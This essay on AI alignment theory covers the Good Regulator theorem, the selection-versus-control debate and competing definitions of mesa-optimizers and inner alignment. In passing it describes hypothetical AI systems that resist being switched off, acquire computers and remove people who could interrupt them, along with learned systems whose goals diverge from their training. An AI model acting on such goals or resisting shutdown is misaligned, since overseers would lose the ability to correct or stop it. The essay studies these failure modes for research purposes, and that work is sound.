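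The general argument is the same. Shifting probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always lowers the entropy, so a regulator that randomizes between different outcomes can't be optimal. Randomizing between responses with the same outcome doesn't raise the entropy, but Conant and Ashby called it unnecessary complexity and removed it, which leaves a single response for each state.

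From this they concluded that designers of regulators now had to make models, which had previously been optional. They also concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment, to the extent that it regulates successfully and efficiently.

Critics accept the proof but not these conclusions. The weakest point is the definition of "model", which includes any function of the system's state. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, observed that a regulator that just copies its input would qualify. Harwood added that in some situations the best regulator gives the same response whatever the system does, and it is hard to see what such a regulator models. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* calls the theorem correct but trivial. Conant and Ashby partly anticipated this problem, remarking before they stated the theorem that one could seemingly make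 almost any such assertion true by adjusting the definitions.

Wentworth also noticed that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system's state. Real regulators have only sensor readings and may have to work out the state from them. Even when the readings are good enough for that, the theorem shows only that the best regulator behaves as if it first reconstructs the state and then acts, not that it actually reconstructs anything.

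Low entropy is also a strange standard of success. Harwood repeats an example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350 degrees Fahrenheit (about 177 degrees Celsius), which counts as excellent regulation by this measure.

Wentworth repaired the theorem by finding conditions that force a regulator to store a model. The regulator receives some information early and more later, and in between it stores as little as it can without making its decisions worse. The later information determines which problem it faces. The possible problems are so varied that any difference in the probabilities it should assign to the system's states changes the best decision in at least one of them. Under these conditions, the memory must hold exactly the probabilities that the early information justifies. Similarly, a traveller who studies a city in the morning but learns only at noon where to go has to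 remember whatever might matter for any destination. A thermostat doesn't need to do this because it has only one task.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) keeps the slogan but changes what it means to have a model. Artificial life researchers had built many simple simulated creatures and robots that do their tasks with no apparent model, and Virgo and colleagues wanted a theorem that covers these as well.

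They describe an agent and its environment as two machines that exchange actions and sensor readings in discrete steps, without randomness. An observer chooses a "good set" of combined states of the two machines that count as success, such as all those in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a "regulating set", a non-empty collection of combined states that the machines never leave once they are in it.

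The observer can then read beliefs off the regulating set. When the agent is in state *x*, the observer attributes to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states

*B*(*x*) = all *y* such that (*x*, *y*) is in the regulating set.

Suppose that a thermostat's heater is on only when the room is between 19 and 21 degrees, and off only when it is between 21 and 25. An observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is between 19 and 21 degrees. When a new reading switches the heater off, the attributed belief becomes that the room is between 21 and 25. Virgo and colleagues proved that such beliefs always imply that the goal is being achieved, and that they always update consistently, which means that a new belief never rules out a state that is still possible given the old belief, the action and the reading. Virgo and colleagues also proved the converse, that an agent is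 a good regulator if an observer can interpret it in this way with the real environment as its model.

Unlike the 1970 theorem, this one covers every good regulator, including needlessly complicated ones. But the model depends partly on the observer, who decides where the agent ends, what its goal is and which regulating set to use. Another observer could therefore attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat.

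The model may also be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief an observer attributes to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, and expect many systems to fall somewhere in between. They therefore reject the advice Conant and Ashby drew from their theorem, that a designer should always begin by building a model.

I think this deals with the apparent counterexamples, though only by making it very easy to have a model.

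A world model in the stronger sense is a part of the system that predicts what would follow from an action. Neither the doorstop nor the thermostat has such a part, and we can tell whether a controller has one only by examining its mechanism.

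## Where the line between selection and control falls

Simulated annealing is clearly selection and a thermostat is clearly control, but many systems have features of both. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski considered four criteria for classifying every system, and each had problems.

### Four candidate criteria

Demski first drew the line by whether a process gets full feedback on each option, which annealing gets on every route and a missile gets only when its flight is over. This suggests a scale based on the resources needed to score an option. If scoring takes none, a process can try everything and output the best. As scoring takes more, the process can try fewer options and has to choose them more carefully. If scoring is infeasible, the process has to produce a single untested option, which Demski agreed is pure control.

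But feedback can be poor in selection and perfect in control. A chess program can't calculate the true value of a move, because it would have to follow every continuation to the end of the game, so it looks some moves ahead and estimates the value of the positions it reaches. Demski still counted this game-tree search as selection. He also counted stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, which adjusts the weights using noisy estimates of the error. A thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller, because it wouldn't try anything out.

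Demski then considered whether the distinction depends on each choice affecting later ones, as it typically does in control. A chess player who loses a queen, for example, has fewer good moves afterwards. His counterexample is the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler chooses repeatedly between slot machines with unknown odds. The odds never change, so no pull makes a later one better or worse, but Demski still considered this a control problem because the gambler receives the result of each pull and doesn't just learn from it.

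Suppose a gambler has 100 free pulls to divide between two machines. One pays £1 on 60% of pulls and the other pays £1 on 40%, but the gambler doesn't know which is which. Playing each machine 50 times earns £50 on average, and the machine that pays more often is the better one about 98% of the time. Playing each machine 10 times and then staying with whichever has paid more earns about £55 on average, but the gambler settles on the better machine only about 81% of the time. So an even split suits someone who only wants to identify the better machine, and settling early suits someone who wants the money.

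The bandit problem suggests another test, whether optimization is offline or online, which depends on whether results along the way count. A company can train a neural network in private for millions of steps before the network does anything useful, but would not do this on a live website. Even a network that starts out good enough can get worse for a while during training. Demski thought that researchers sometimes mix up the two settings. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good actions, grew out of the problem of an agent that has to learn while it acts. Researchers now often use it just to produce a finished agent, so Demski found it less surprising that other search methods had done better on some problems. He thought this test was the best so far, although evolution is still a counterexample.

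Finally, Demski considered the difference between internal structure and outward effect. "Selection" describes a mechanism that generates options and scores them, while "control" means that something steers well, however it works inside. But people can examine either kind of process in both ways. A researcher who checks how a trained network performs on new data is treating the learning algorithm as if it had only one chance in the real world, and an engineer can look inside a controller for parts that work as beliefs, goals and plans. He therefore raised the possibility that selection and control are two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object.

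### Searches inside controllers

A chess program is both a controller and a selector. During a game it is a controller, because it can't take a move back and every move changes which positions can follow. While choosing a move it is a selector, because it can try a queen sacrifice in its search, find that the sacrifice fails, and discard it with nothing lost but time. Demski observed that putting a search inside a controller is the best way anyone knows to build a powerful controller. The chess program meets the internal-search definition. A guided missile may not, even if it predicts where its target will be, because it may calculate its course from a formula without comparing alternatives.

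Demski used to define an agent as both a searcher and a controller, something that uses an internal search to accomplish a task in the outside world. He later thought this might be too restrictive. In *Selection vs Control* he had already written that things less sophisticated than a chess program start to seem agent-like, and plants achieve complicated results in complicated surroundings without any apparent search. One reply to his definition was that evolution searches by repeated control, while humans control by repeated search.

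Selection can also produce controllers. Engineers may train a network to steer a robot by testing many versions of the network in a physics simulation, and evolution produced nervous systems through selection among animals in the real world.

A search also requires control, because the searcher must decide what to try next. Suppose a car maker has a thousand possible bumper designs and can afford 20 crash tests. No test can be undone, and each leaves less money for the others, so the engineers are acting as a controller whose goal is to find a good bumper quickly. They might fit a statistical model to the results so far, then search the model for the test they would learn the most from. This second search would be part of the controller, which is itself part of the original search. Demski pointed out that some real algorithms build models of where the good options lie, though planning each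 test with such a model is worthwhile only when tests are expensive.

These nested cases explain why he leaned towards comparing the distinction to the one between map and territory. A navigation app may compare thousands of routes and choose the shortest one on its map, which doesn't show that a bridge on that route closed yesterday. The app has done perfectly as a selector, because no route on the map is shorter, but the driver still arrives late. A search can do only as well as its model allows, while people judge an agent by what actually happens, so the quality of the search is not a measure of the journey's success.

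The comparison doesn't fit evolution, which tests real organisms and has no map. Demski ended by admitting he was probably "still somewhat confused about the whole selection vs control issue", particularly about how decision theory can apply to things in the world. A reader who had studied both numerical optimization and control systems welcomed the distinction but doubted that it could predict much. A robot built around one strategy can in principle imitate one built around another, so we may not be able to predict a robot's behaviour from its structure. The reader found the distinction more useful for widening the range of futures to consider than for narrowing it.

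### One target, two methods

The same task can often be done by either selection or control. *Control vs Selection* compares the person with the teleporter to a missile that steers towards more heat. Suppose the target is a hot engine somewhere in a square 10 km across. The missile turns towards increasing heat and may hit the engine after flying a few kilometres. The person could check points 10 metres apart, in about a million trips, and then choose the hottest.

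Steering takes far less effort here, but it works only if the temperature keeps increasing all the way to the engine. If there is a campfire nearby, the missile may fly into it. The person with the teleporter will find both the campfire and the engine and can choose between them.

In the same post, a house builder can either compare several blueprints and build only the best, or start building at once and make changes along the way. To the post's author, selection suggests that much of the work happens in the optimizer's mind, though the author was unsure others would agree. The teleporter counts against this, because its user visits real places and needs no model of them. Trying several options is separate from using a model, though the two often go together.

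### Searching the map or the territory

In *Search in Territory vs Search in Map* (2021), John Wentworth based his own division on the model. In his example, someone searches a pile of rocks for the heaviest one that does not outweigh a reference weight. With a balance, the person compares each rock with the reference, throws it away if it is heavier, and otherwise compares it with the best rock so far and keeps the heavier of the two. Alternatively, the person can weigh every rock on a scale, enter the results in a spreadsheet, and make the same comparisons between the numbers. The algorithm is the same, but it runs on the rocks themselves in the first case and on a map of them in the second.

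The balance requires fewer assumptions than the spreadsheet, which will give the wrong answer if the scale drifts, the measurements are too coarse, or someone picks up the wrong rock at the end. For a similar reason, many feedback controllers work well even when the designer's model is slightly wrong.

A map is useful because people can make it before they know exactly what they will need, and then use it many times. With only a balance, they can prepare for any reference weight by sorting the rocks by weight, which takes about 10,000 comparisons for 1,000 rocks. Wentworth thought they would have to compare every pair, which takes about 500,000, but readers pointed out that sorting is enough. Finding the right rock for a new reference weight then takes about 10 comparisons, whereas going through the unsorted pile can take up to 2,000. If each unsorted search takes 2,000, sorting first takes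 fewer comparisons in total from the sixth reference weight on.

Wentworth argued that his distinction is usually the right one to use where people speak of selection and control, mainly because alternatives that never happened exist only in a model. Evolution then belongs with the thermostat, because both work directly on the world. Evolution samples only a tiny part of the space of all DNA sequences, so it does not search that space as a whole. This settles how to classify evolution, the case that gave Demski the most trouble. But Wentworth's examples of optimization in the territory include water flowing downhill, so his distinction relies on a separate test for what counts as an optimizer.

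Some readers doubted that the distinction is real. One objected that a map is also a physical thing, and therefore part of the territory. Others thought it a matter of degree, as when someone looks for a place using both a phone map and their own eyes. Mixed cases exist, but the distinction still has practical consequences. For example, a typing error in the spreadsheet can lead someone to pick the wrong rock, which can't happen with a balance.

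### Solving a problem or changing the surroundings

Joar Skalse, who helped develop the internal-search definition, distinguished two meanings of "optimizer" in *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019). Something can be an optimizer because it solves a computational optimization problem, or because it reliably pushes its environment in a certain direction.

One of Skalse's examples is a linear program solver, which might work out how a factory can make the most profit with limited labour and materials. If someone connects the solver to a robot's motors without any particular plan, it will still solve problems, but there is no reason to expect its output to push the robot's surroundings in any one direction. His opposite example is a simple reinforcement learning agent that stores a table of how well each action works in each situation. It learns to steer its environment, but he wrote that it runs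 no optimization algorithm inside. This example is less clear-cut, because the agent arguably does a very small search when it looks along a row of the table for the highest number.

Demski commented that he was fairly sure Skalse's distinction was the same as his own, though his version was broader and less precise. They differ, however, in that Skalse's two meanings answer separate questions, so it isn't puzzling that a chess program can be an optimizer in both senses.

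Whether something steers can also depend on what people do with its output. One reader imagined encoding how the world works as a logical formula and asking a powerful solver for actions that would achieve some goal. Another asked how to classify the system if it found the plan but did not carry it out. The first replied that it would then seem only to solve a problem, whereas a solver that acted in the world would seem to be an optimizer in both senses.

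Skalse anticipated the objection that a computer has no sharp boundary, so a solver is just an optimizer whose environment is the computer's memory. He asked readers to compare a computer that solves very large linear programs quickly with one that solves linear programs and also tries to stop people from switching it off. The two are different, and the first might even be the better solver. A reader insisted that every solver must affect its surroundings because it is a physical machine. Others answered that affecting something is different from steering it, since a computer warms its room but doesn't bring it to any particular temperature.

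The distinction matters for an argument in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom suggested that software looking for the best way to solve a problem might produce a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and removing people who could interrupt it. Skalse objected that the argument doesn't explain how the software gets from solving a problem to steering what happens. In the argument's defence, a reader described a system that searches for whatever program would produce the answer soonest. If the system can run any program it finds, it might choose one that acquires more hardware. This supplies the missing step, but only for systems with this design.

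### Systems that return to their course

Alex Flint defined an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from any point in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. This definition does not separate the optimizer from its surroundings.

One of his examples is a computer that finds the square root of 2 by minimizing (*x*² − 2)². The program starts with a guess and repeatedly moves it downhill in proportion to the slope. If it starts at 1 and moves by a tenth of the slope, it reaches 1.4, then about 1.422 and 1.409, and settles at 1.414. If someone changes the stored number to 1.8 halfway through, the next three values are about 0.91, 1.33 and 1.45, and the program again settles at 1.414. A ball in a valley is also an optimizing system, and so is a tree, which keeps growing towards its full size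 after someone cuts off a branch. A satellite is not, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. A capped bottle of water is not one either, because the water starts in the target set and the basin is no larger than the target.

Flint's definition covers both thermostats and many computer searches. Adam Shimi, another AI safety researcher, used it to replace Demski's selection and control with *internal optimization*, which is search inside a system, and *external optimization*, which is optimization in Flint's sense. He considered internal optimization a special case of external optimization. A critic replied that a search can run perfectly on a false model and achieve nothing in the outside world. Shimi answered that the search still reliably pushes the computer's own memory towards a solution. This answer works only if the memory counts as part of what the system optimizes, and it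 doesn't help predict whether the search will affect the rest of the world.

One reader objected that Flint's definition includes nearly everything. Leaves decay into dirt from almost any starting condition, so by that definition they would be optimizing for dirt. Flint replied that decay increases entropy, which here reflects the number of ways the atoms could be arranged. Matter can be dirt in so many ways that the target set is almost as large as the set of all configurations, whereas the definition requires a small target set.

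The reply rules out too much, because a ball coming to rest at the bottom of a valley also increases entropy as its energy turns into heat. Another reader made the same point about a mushroom growing in a sealed container. The original critic also offered cases that don't depend on decay into dirt, such as a leaf turning yellow in the sun and a knife getting blunter with use. Flint accepted some odd cases, including a black hole that draws in the matter around it, and acknowledged that he had not yet found a good definition of agency.

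Another objection is that the definition leaves out some real optimizers. To minimize (*x* − 3)², a program can work out the slope, 2(*x* − 3), set it to zero and solve for *x* = 3. It doesn't start with a guess and improve it, so there are no intermediate guesses to disturb. Shimi suggested treating the computer's initial physical state as the starting point. The critic replied that this state may lie entirely outside the target set, whereas Flint's definition requires the target set to lie within a larger set of starting points. The critic seems right that the definition fits this case badly. An engineer would call the program an optimizer because of the problem it solves, whether or not it reaches the answer in stages.

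The one-step solver is also a problem for Demski's division, because it doesn't try out any options. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), he called "search" an "incredibly ambiguous concept" and arranged the possibilities on a continuum. It starts with brute-force search, followed by searches that use shortcuts, methods such as binary search, which halves the remaining range at each step, and direct solutions by calculus. Decision trees come next, and then lookup tables, which store an answer for every case. Demski saw no need to draw a line on this continuum when the concern is harm, because two systems that steer equally well towards a bad outcome are equally worrying. That is reasonable for judging danger, but it doesn't help predict how a system will behave in new circumstances, where a lookup table has no stored answer and a search may still find one.

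### Selected for a result or predicting it

In *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive*, Raymond Douglas (2026) proposes a newer division based on prediction. Something may be very good at achieving a result because predictions about how to achieve it guide its behaviour, or because selection shaped that behaviour. Bacteria becoming resistant to an antibiotic is an example of selection, and a hacker working out how to enter a secure system is an example of prediction. Dog breeding mixes the two, because breeders predict what their choices will produce.

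Douglas warned against mistaking selection for prediction. This mistake can lead someone to assume that a system intends the results it gets, or that it will keep getting them in unfamiliar conditions. He thought political extremists often notice correctly that things are arranged to their disadvantage, but overestimate how much of this anyone designed.

This division differs from Demski's. Demski counts both gradient descent and game-tree search as selection, but Douglas lists gradient descent as selective and game-tree search as predictive. One of Douglas's readers suggested that prediction often uses selection internally, since a predictor may consider several possibilities and keep the one that fits best.

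Another reader doubted that gradient descent is selection, because it has no pool of candidates and rejects none. Someone replied that it can be seen as choosing, among all the small changes available, the one that seems to reduce the error fastest. David Manheim, who developed Demski's distinction further, had discussed the method in *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* (2019). He thought it was a little closer to control than random sampling is, because it moves through the space of options, but still selection in almost all its uses. That fits the usual case, in which the developer keeps the final network and doesn't care how badly the earlier versions performed.

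### Only one career

Richard Ngo (2026) applied the distinction to human lives in *On Goal-Models*. He suggested that people often pursue a goal by keeping a picture of how they want the world to be and moving towards it, without scoring every possible outcome. Similarly, a rocket locked on a target checks whether it is on course and adjusts, without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction.

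Ngo thought that control describes people best when they are already close to their goal. The head of a company can concentrate on keeping it growing steadily. A school student who wants to run a major company is too far from that goal to steer towards it, and must first select a plan by how likely it is to succeed. A dancer who is practising or performing is carrying out a control process, but first had to choose a piece, a style and a career.

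These examples suggest that control follows a course already set by selection. Ngo suggested that control also comes before selection. In his view, people select plans that fit their idea of themselves, such as being a good or successful person, and adjust their lives to maintain that idea. When a reader asked where such identities come from, he answered that people prefer those that fit their earlier identities, and that the process ultimately goes back to what the brain rewarded in the past.

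Another reader objected that the student and the dancer are still doing control by Demski's standard, because each has only one career. In this reader's view, the distinction depends on how much a person has to predict using a model of the world. A better example of selection, on this view, would be a dancer who learns half a dozen dances and performs them all for a coach, who picks the best. The coach has seen every option and only has to guess how much a competition judge's taste will differ. A dancer who chooses a dance before learning it also has to predict how well they will perform it.

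The objection is correct about the career, because no one can try one out and then start over. But a student who compares several plans in their head is still selecting among them, much as a chess program selects among moves it may never play. Living out the chosen plan is control, and even a good plan may not lead to a good career.

### How proxies fail

The line matters to Manheim because pursuing a proxy, a measure that stands in for the real goal, tends to go wrong differently in selection than in control. He builds on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure often stops being a good guide once people try to maximize it. In selection, it is usually possible to test an option without changing anything else, but in pure control the only way to find out what a state is like is to enter it, which may be irreversible.

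Selection is especially prone to errors that grow with the number of options. Suppose engineers simulate rocket designs and build the one with the highest score. The designs' true quality and the simulation's random errors both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the engineers compare ten designs, the winner's score will be about 11 points too high on average. If they compare a thousand, it will be about 23 points too high, because a design is more likely to come first if the simulation overrates it. The larger search still produces a better rocket on average.

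The search can also reach extremes where the proxy no longer works. A lighter rocket is cheaper, and Manheim's post describes designers who cut so much weight that they create a structural weakness without noticing. The rocket may pass every test and fail only in a situation nobody tested.

Control is more exposed than selection to causal failures, in which an action breaks something the measure depends on. Manheim gives the example of a person filling a cup. Pouring in so much water that it spills is a failure at an extreme, while moving the cup close to a wall to catch more water and breaking it against the wall is a causal failure. One wrong movement can cause such a failure, without a long search or an extreme score.

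Demski at first replied that the idea of a proxy might apply only to selection, except perhaps for the causal failures. A selection process has a definite score that people can compare with the real goal, but they can only infer what a controller is aiming at. He soon softened this view, saying that applying the categories to controllers was more complicated but not necessarily wrong.

Selection and control differ in degree, because tests can have lasting effects too. Enough failed rockets could leave debris in space that makes later tests more likely to end in a collision. But designers who find that a simulation misled them can usually correct it and run the search again. A person who breaks the cup they are filling has to carry on without it, and a robot that breaks its cup may keep pouring if its model still contains one.

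## A definition of optimizer written to include humans

People compare options in their heads and also steer by what they see, so a definition built on either activity alone covers only part of what they do. Steven Byrnes addressed this problem with a foresight-based definition in a terminology note in *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"*. He defined an optimizer as an algorithm that uses foresight or planning to search over possible actions in pursuit of a particular goal. To include humans, he also counted algorithms that sometimes choose actions for other reasons, and perhaps have inconsistent goals that depend on the context, "as long as they at least sometimes use foresight / planning to pursue goals".

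### What Byrnes kept and what he dropped

Byrnes said he was following *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), the source of the internal-search definition, but his wording differs from the paper's in almost every part.

| | Internal-search definition | Foresight-based definition |
|---|---|---|
| What the system searches | Outputs, policies, plans, strategies or similar | Possible actions |
| How it searches | Any internal search | Foresight or planning |
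| What guides the choice | An objective function that scores the options | A goal |
| Where the objective is | Explicitly represented inside the system | No condition |
| Whether goals must be consistent | One objective function | Goals may conflict and vary with context |
| How much of its behaviour comes from search | Not stated | At least some |

The biggest change, which Byrnes did not mention, is that his definition requires only that the system pursue a goal, while the 2019 wording requires it to contain an explicit rule for scoring options. Someone who plans a route home to avoid the rain clearly has a goal, but nobody knows whether their brain contains anything like a score for each route.

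Byrnes also required an optimizer to choose between actions and predict what they would lead to. A program that tries whole numbers one by one and keeps whichever comes closest to solving an equation meets the 2019 definition, because it has options, a search and an explicit score. It doesn't meet Byrnes's, because it neither chooses between actions nor predicts their results. His definition is looser than the 2019 one about goals but stricter about the kind of search.

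The words "at least sometimes" may change the definition less than they seem to, because the 2019 wording doesn't specify how much of a system's behaviour has to come from search. Byrnes also called his optimizers the "selection" type, after Demski. That label fits the planning, but a person who plans and then acts is a controller with a selection process inside, like a chess program during a game.

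### Found by a search or steered by rewards

Byrnes needed a definition because he was comparing two ways developers might end up with a highly intelligent optimizer. Both raise the problem of *inner alignment*. Developers typically train a system with a loss function, a formula that scores how badly the system is doing. On AXRP, Hubinger described outer alignment as matching that formula to what people want, and inner alignment as matching the system's actual objective to the formula.

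In the first scenario, from the 2019 paper, a base optimizer such as gradient descent searches over algorithms and may select a mesa-optimizer. Nobody wrote the resulting algorithm, so people need special tools to tell whether it has an objective and what that objective is.

In Byrnes's second scenario, the *steered optimizer*, programmers write the inner algorithm themselves and design it to learn about the world, plan and act. It starts in a simple state that they understand and becomes harder to understand as it learns, much as a brain accumulates experience between birth and adulthood. Another part of the system monitors and steers it, in the simplest case by calculating rewards. The inner algorithm tries to work out what brings the rewards, adopts that as a goal and plans how to get more of it. Because nobody resets it along the way, it might need only one very long run, whereas Byrnes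 supposed that a search over algorithms would need millions.

Byrnes thought it might be impossible for the programmers to write the goal into the inner algorithm, because the algorithm has to build its picture of the world from scratch. If they want it to make paperclips, they can't refer to paperclips in the code, since the system has no concept of a paperclip until it has run for a while. They have to steer it as it learns. Besides sending rewards, they might inspect and edit its goals, or give it a way to turn spoken commands into goals.

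Byrnes expected developers to find this route easier than a search over algorithms, partly because each trial in such a search might have to last long enough for the system to learn about the world from scratch. Evolution works this way, and testing a single set of genes can take decades. Writing in 2020, he could not name anyone building a steered optimizer.

He did think that nature had built some. In his view, learning and planning in the human brain centre on the neocortex, its outer layer, while the structures beneath, which he calls the subcortex, do the steering. For example, when someone tries a new food and finds that it tastes amazing, the subcortex has sent a steering signal, and the person now has the goal of eating that food again. They may make elaborate plans to do so, such as shopping at a different grocery store. The brain also fits the first scenario, because evolution searched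 over designs for the whole brain.

This picture explains both halves of the terminology note. Steering adds goals one by one as a person has new experiences, so the goals may not be consistent. The failure Byrnes had in mind requires foresight. His example is a person who refuses to try a drug for fear of becoming addicted, because they predict that it would give them a goal they don't want to have. If an all-powerful alien had designed the brain to make people want the drug, its design would fail with anyone who understood what the drug does. Byrnes added that practically every "productivity hack" is a scheme to manipulate one's own future rewards. An owner's control of a thermostat can't fail in this way, because the thermostat can't predict that someone is about to turn its dial.

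People don't always resist being steered. A commenter called Pongo regards the steering as a source of true values, and would want to remain open to finding an endless life of eating wonderful cake in an endless forest empty once it happened, even though it might sound perfect beforehand. Byrnes answered that this depends on the goal. He enjoys chocolate and wouldn't mind if he stopped enjoying it one day. But if trying to make the world a better place stopped feeling fulfilling, he would want to alter his brain until it felt fulfilling again. He suggested, though he wasn't sure, that people protect their goals for the outside world more than goals that mainly affect themselves.

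The account of the neocortex is Byrnes's own hypothesis about how the brain works, "more or less". His definition doesn't depend on that hypothesis, because people meet it if they sometimes plan, whichever part of the brain does the planning.

### The argument for including humans

Byrnes gave no reason in the note for wanting humans to count. Matthew Barnett's earlier post, *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, supplies most of an argument:

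1. Humans are the standard example of what the word is for.
2. A definition that excludes its own standard example fails.
3. The internal-search definition excludes humans.
4. So researchers should loosen the definition.

Barnett asserted the first and third premises and treated the result as a contradiction, but he didn't draw this conclusion. He proposed that researchers talk less about mesa-optimizers and more about *malign generalization*, a term he took from Hjalmar Wijk. Malign generalization happens when a system trained to do one thing does another in deployment, with results so bad that its developers would have preferred it to fail completely. Byrnes loosened the definition and Barnett turned to a different concept, so the three premises show at most that something has to change.

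### Whether the strict definition excludes humans

The third premise led to the longest argument under Barnett's post. He suspected that the brain usually considers three or four alternatives at most when it makes a decision. In his view, most of the decision-making happens when heuristics produce those few candidates. He also saw little reason to think that the brain makes the final choice by comparing them against an explicit objective function. He had in mind ordinary behaviour such as walking around, looking for food, talking to people and doing a job.

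Wei Dai, another participant in these debates, objected that the attackers of 11 September 2001 had surely searched through possible plans for one that scored well by their objective. Barnett agreed that some deliberation qualifies. He said it would certainly count if someone listed all their possible actions in a spreadsheet, wrote down what each would cost and chose the cheapest, and that perhaps terrorist organizations do a lot of this. A commenter gave the example of a person trying to get out of debt, and asked whether Barnett meant to exclude systems that optimize explicitly only some of the time. Barnett replied that very little human optimization is explicit, so an explicit utility function describes human behaviour badly.

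That reply doesn't answer the question, because "very little" is more than none and the definition sets no minimum. If occasional search is enough, the debtor with a budget is an optimizer by the 2019 definition too, as long as the objective is explicit.

Wei Dai also questioned Barnett about that condition, asking whether an objective counts as explicit if it is encoded in the connections of a network of neurons, as a person's presumably is, or whether it must be written in symbols. Barnett answered that an objective is explicit if someone could easily extract it, and predicted that it would be very difficult to extract any coherent reward function from a human brain. He is probably right about the difficulty, but what people can easily extract depends on their tools. By his test, a better brain scanner could make an objective explicit without any change in the brain.

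Vladimir Mikulik and Hubinger, who both helped write the definition, did not treat humans as a clear case either. In *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, Mikulik asked Hubinger whether "mesa-optimizer" means something that literally searches using its objective, or something that is an optimizer in the looser sense in which a human is one. Hubinger replied that he meant the literal sense, and that humans probably qualify but are not typical, which he also told Filan. He would probably not count a mere bag of heuristics, but would count heuristics that guide a planning process. The latter is close to Barnett's picture of the brain, in which heuristics propose a few options and a final stage chooses among them.

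So the third premise is true only if "explicitly represented" means something like "readable". If it means that some state of the brain does the scoring, people probably meet the condition whenever they plan carefully. By dropping the condition, Byrnes removed the need to decide which reading is right.

### Chests and keys

Barnett also gave an example of a program that appears to search but doesn't. In his chests-and-keys environment, a program moves around a maze and is rewarded for opening chests, which requires keys. Heading for the nearest key is a good way to earn that reward. Suppose that training produces a simple neural network that does this. It might follow only two rules: if no key is in sight, it moves along the wall, and if one is, it moves towards it. An observer would still naturally assume that it considers possible moves and picks the one likely to yield the most keys.

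Such a program can still fail in the way that worries safety researchers. If it learned its rules where keys were scarce, it may keep collecting keys it doesn't need in a maze where they are plentiful. Barnett's second complaint about the 2019 definition was that it excludes such failures.

He granted that the network makes one selection, at its last stage, where it takes the move with the highest output number. Whether this amounts to a search with an explicit objective depends on what the numbers represent. Mikulik had discussed a similar case, a training method called DQN, which teaches a network to predict how much reward will follow from each possible action. The program then takes the action with the highest prediction. Mikulik thought this was rudimentary optimization, since the network's outputs literally represent the program's objective, but he was far from confident about where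 DQN belonged. Other methods adjust a program's behaviour directly, and the numbers it produces needn't represent an objective.

Wei Dai had also asked for a realistic case of malign generalization without a mesa-optimizer. Barnett offered one in January 2020, in a follow-up called *malign generalization without internal search*. A program learns to land a simulated spacecraft on the moon. A pair of flags marks each landing pad, but during training every pad is also red. The program could learn rules about red ground, such as running the left thruster at 45% and the right one at 50% whenever the red patch is to the left. If it were then tested with a blue pad and a red crater, it would steer competently into the crater.

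Barnett argued that a much more capable program could have the same structure, with an outer set of rules that call powerful routines for proving theorems or finding the fastest way to Paris. Hubinger saw this as ordinary optimization with an objective that depends on which rule applies. Barnett asked what objective a person would have after being told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. Hubinger considered such piecewise objectives quite natural. He was more worried about an objective that keeps changing in response to the system's own optimization, which he thought was the sort of thing humans seem to do.

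If Hubinger is right about piecewise objectives, the strict definition already allows goals that vary with context, and Byrnes departed from it less than he seemed to. Another reader of the follow-up sketched a creature that cries and flails when in pain and moves forward with a grin when it sees an attractive mate. Otherwise, it searches for the action that would give it the most grandchildren. The reader thought deleting the first two rules would make no meaningful difference to whether the creature is an optimizer. The reader later withdrew the objection this example supported, having misread Barnett as ruling out search altogether. The example is still a good defence of letting optimizers sometimes choose actions for other reasons.

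Neither the key-seeking program nor the simple lander predicts anything, so the foresight-based definition excludes both. Byrnes's change helps with Barnett's complaint about humans, but not with his complaint about failures that occur without search.

### What humans are an example of

The first two premises of the argument also need qualifying. *Risks from Learned Optimization* aims to replace an older term, "optimization daemon", which it describes as potentially misleading. It notes that the term came out of discussions about humans and evolution and carries anthropomorphic connotations as a result. The replacement was therefore meant to create some distance from the human case, even though the paper goes on to use that case as an illustration.

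Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, accepted something like the second premise. He argued that if "mesa-optimizer" doesn't describe humans, then mesa-optimization can't be the right view, and researchers should fall back on malign generalization until they find a better one. He agreed strongly with Barnett's post, but pointed out that Barnett had written it just after a conversation with him, so his agreement was not independent evidence.

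In the comments under Barnett's post, Shah distinguished three levels of concern. The most general is that a trained system might behave badly in new circumstances, in any way. The middle one is that it might behave badly in a way that makes it sensible to call it goal-directed, with a goal different from the one it was trained on. The most specific is that it might contain an explicit search algorithm, world model and utility function. Shah feared that most readers of the 2019 paper came away worrying about the most specific level. He wanted them to worry about the middle one and test their proposed solutions against it.

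Mikulik basically agreed. He usually meant the middle level himself when he said "mesa-optimizer", although he admitted that the term strictly did not allow it. He separated two claims that the paper had combined. He was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, but he wanted to keep "Mesa≠Base", his label for the claim that a system's own goals are in general distinct from the reward that shaped it. He regretted that no term referred to this second claim without also bringing in optimizers, though "inner alignment" came closest.

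Barnett thought it would be enough to redefine an optimizer as anything that makes sense to interpret as having goals, whether or not it searches. The gap between the two goals would then follow from the definition. Unlike Byrnes's looser definition, this one would cover the key-seeking program. Mikulik replied that he wanted a term for the gap that did not depend on any view of what goals are.

With these claims separated, the first premise is ambiguous. Humans are an excellent example of Mikulik's gap because their goals differ from genetic fitness, which is the point the 2019 paper used them to make. This holds however people make decisions. Humans are a much less obvious example of a system that searches with an explicit objective, so someone can accept them as the standard example of the gap and still define "optimizer" in a way that excludes them.

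The second premise is too strong in any case. A technical definition can exclude a familiar example if the things it does cover have something important in common. Zoologists, for example, define fish so that whales are excluded, although people once thought of whales as typical fish. Under the internal-search definition, each system covered would have an objective that researchers could find inside it and check. Barnett worried that this method would fail on systems without a clear objective, including dangerous ones.

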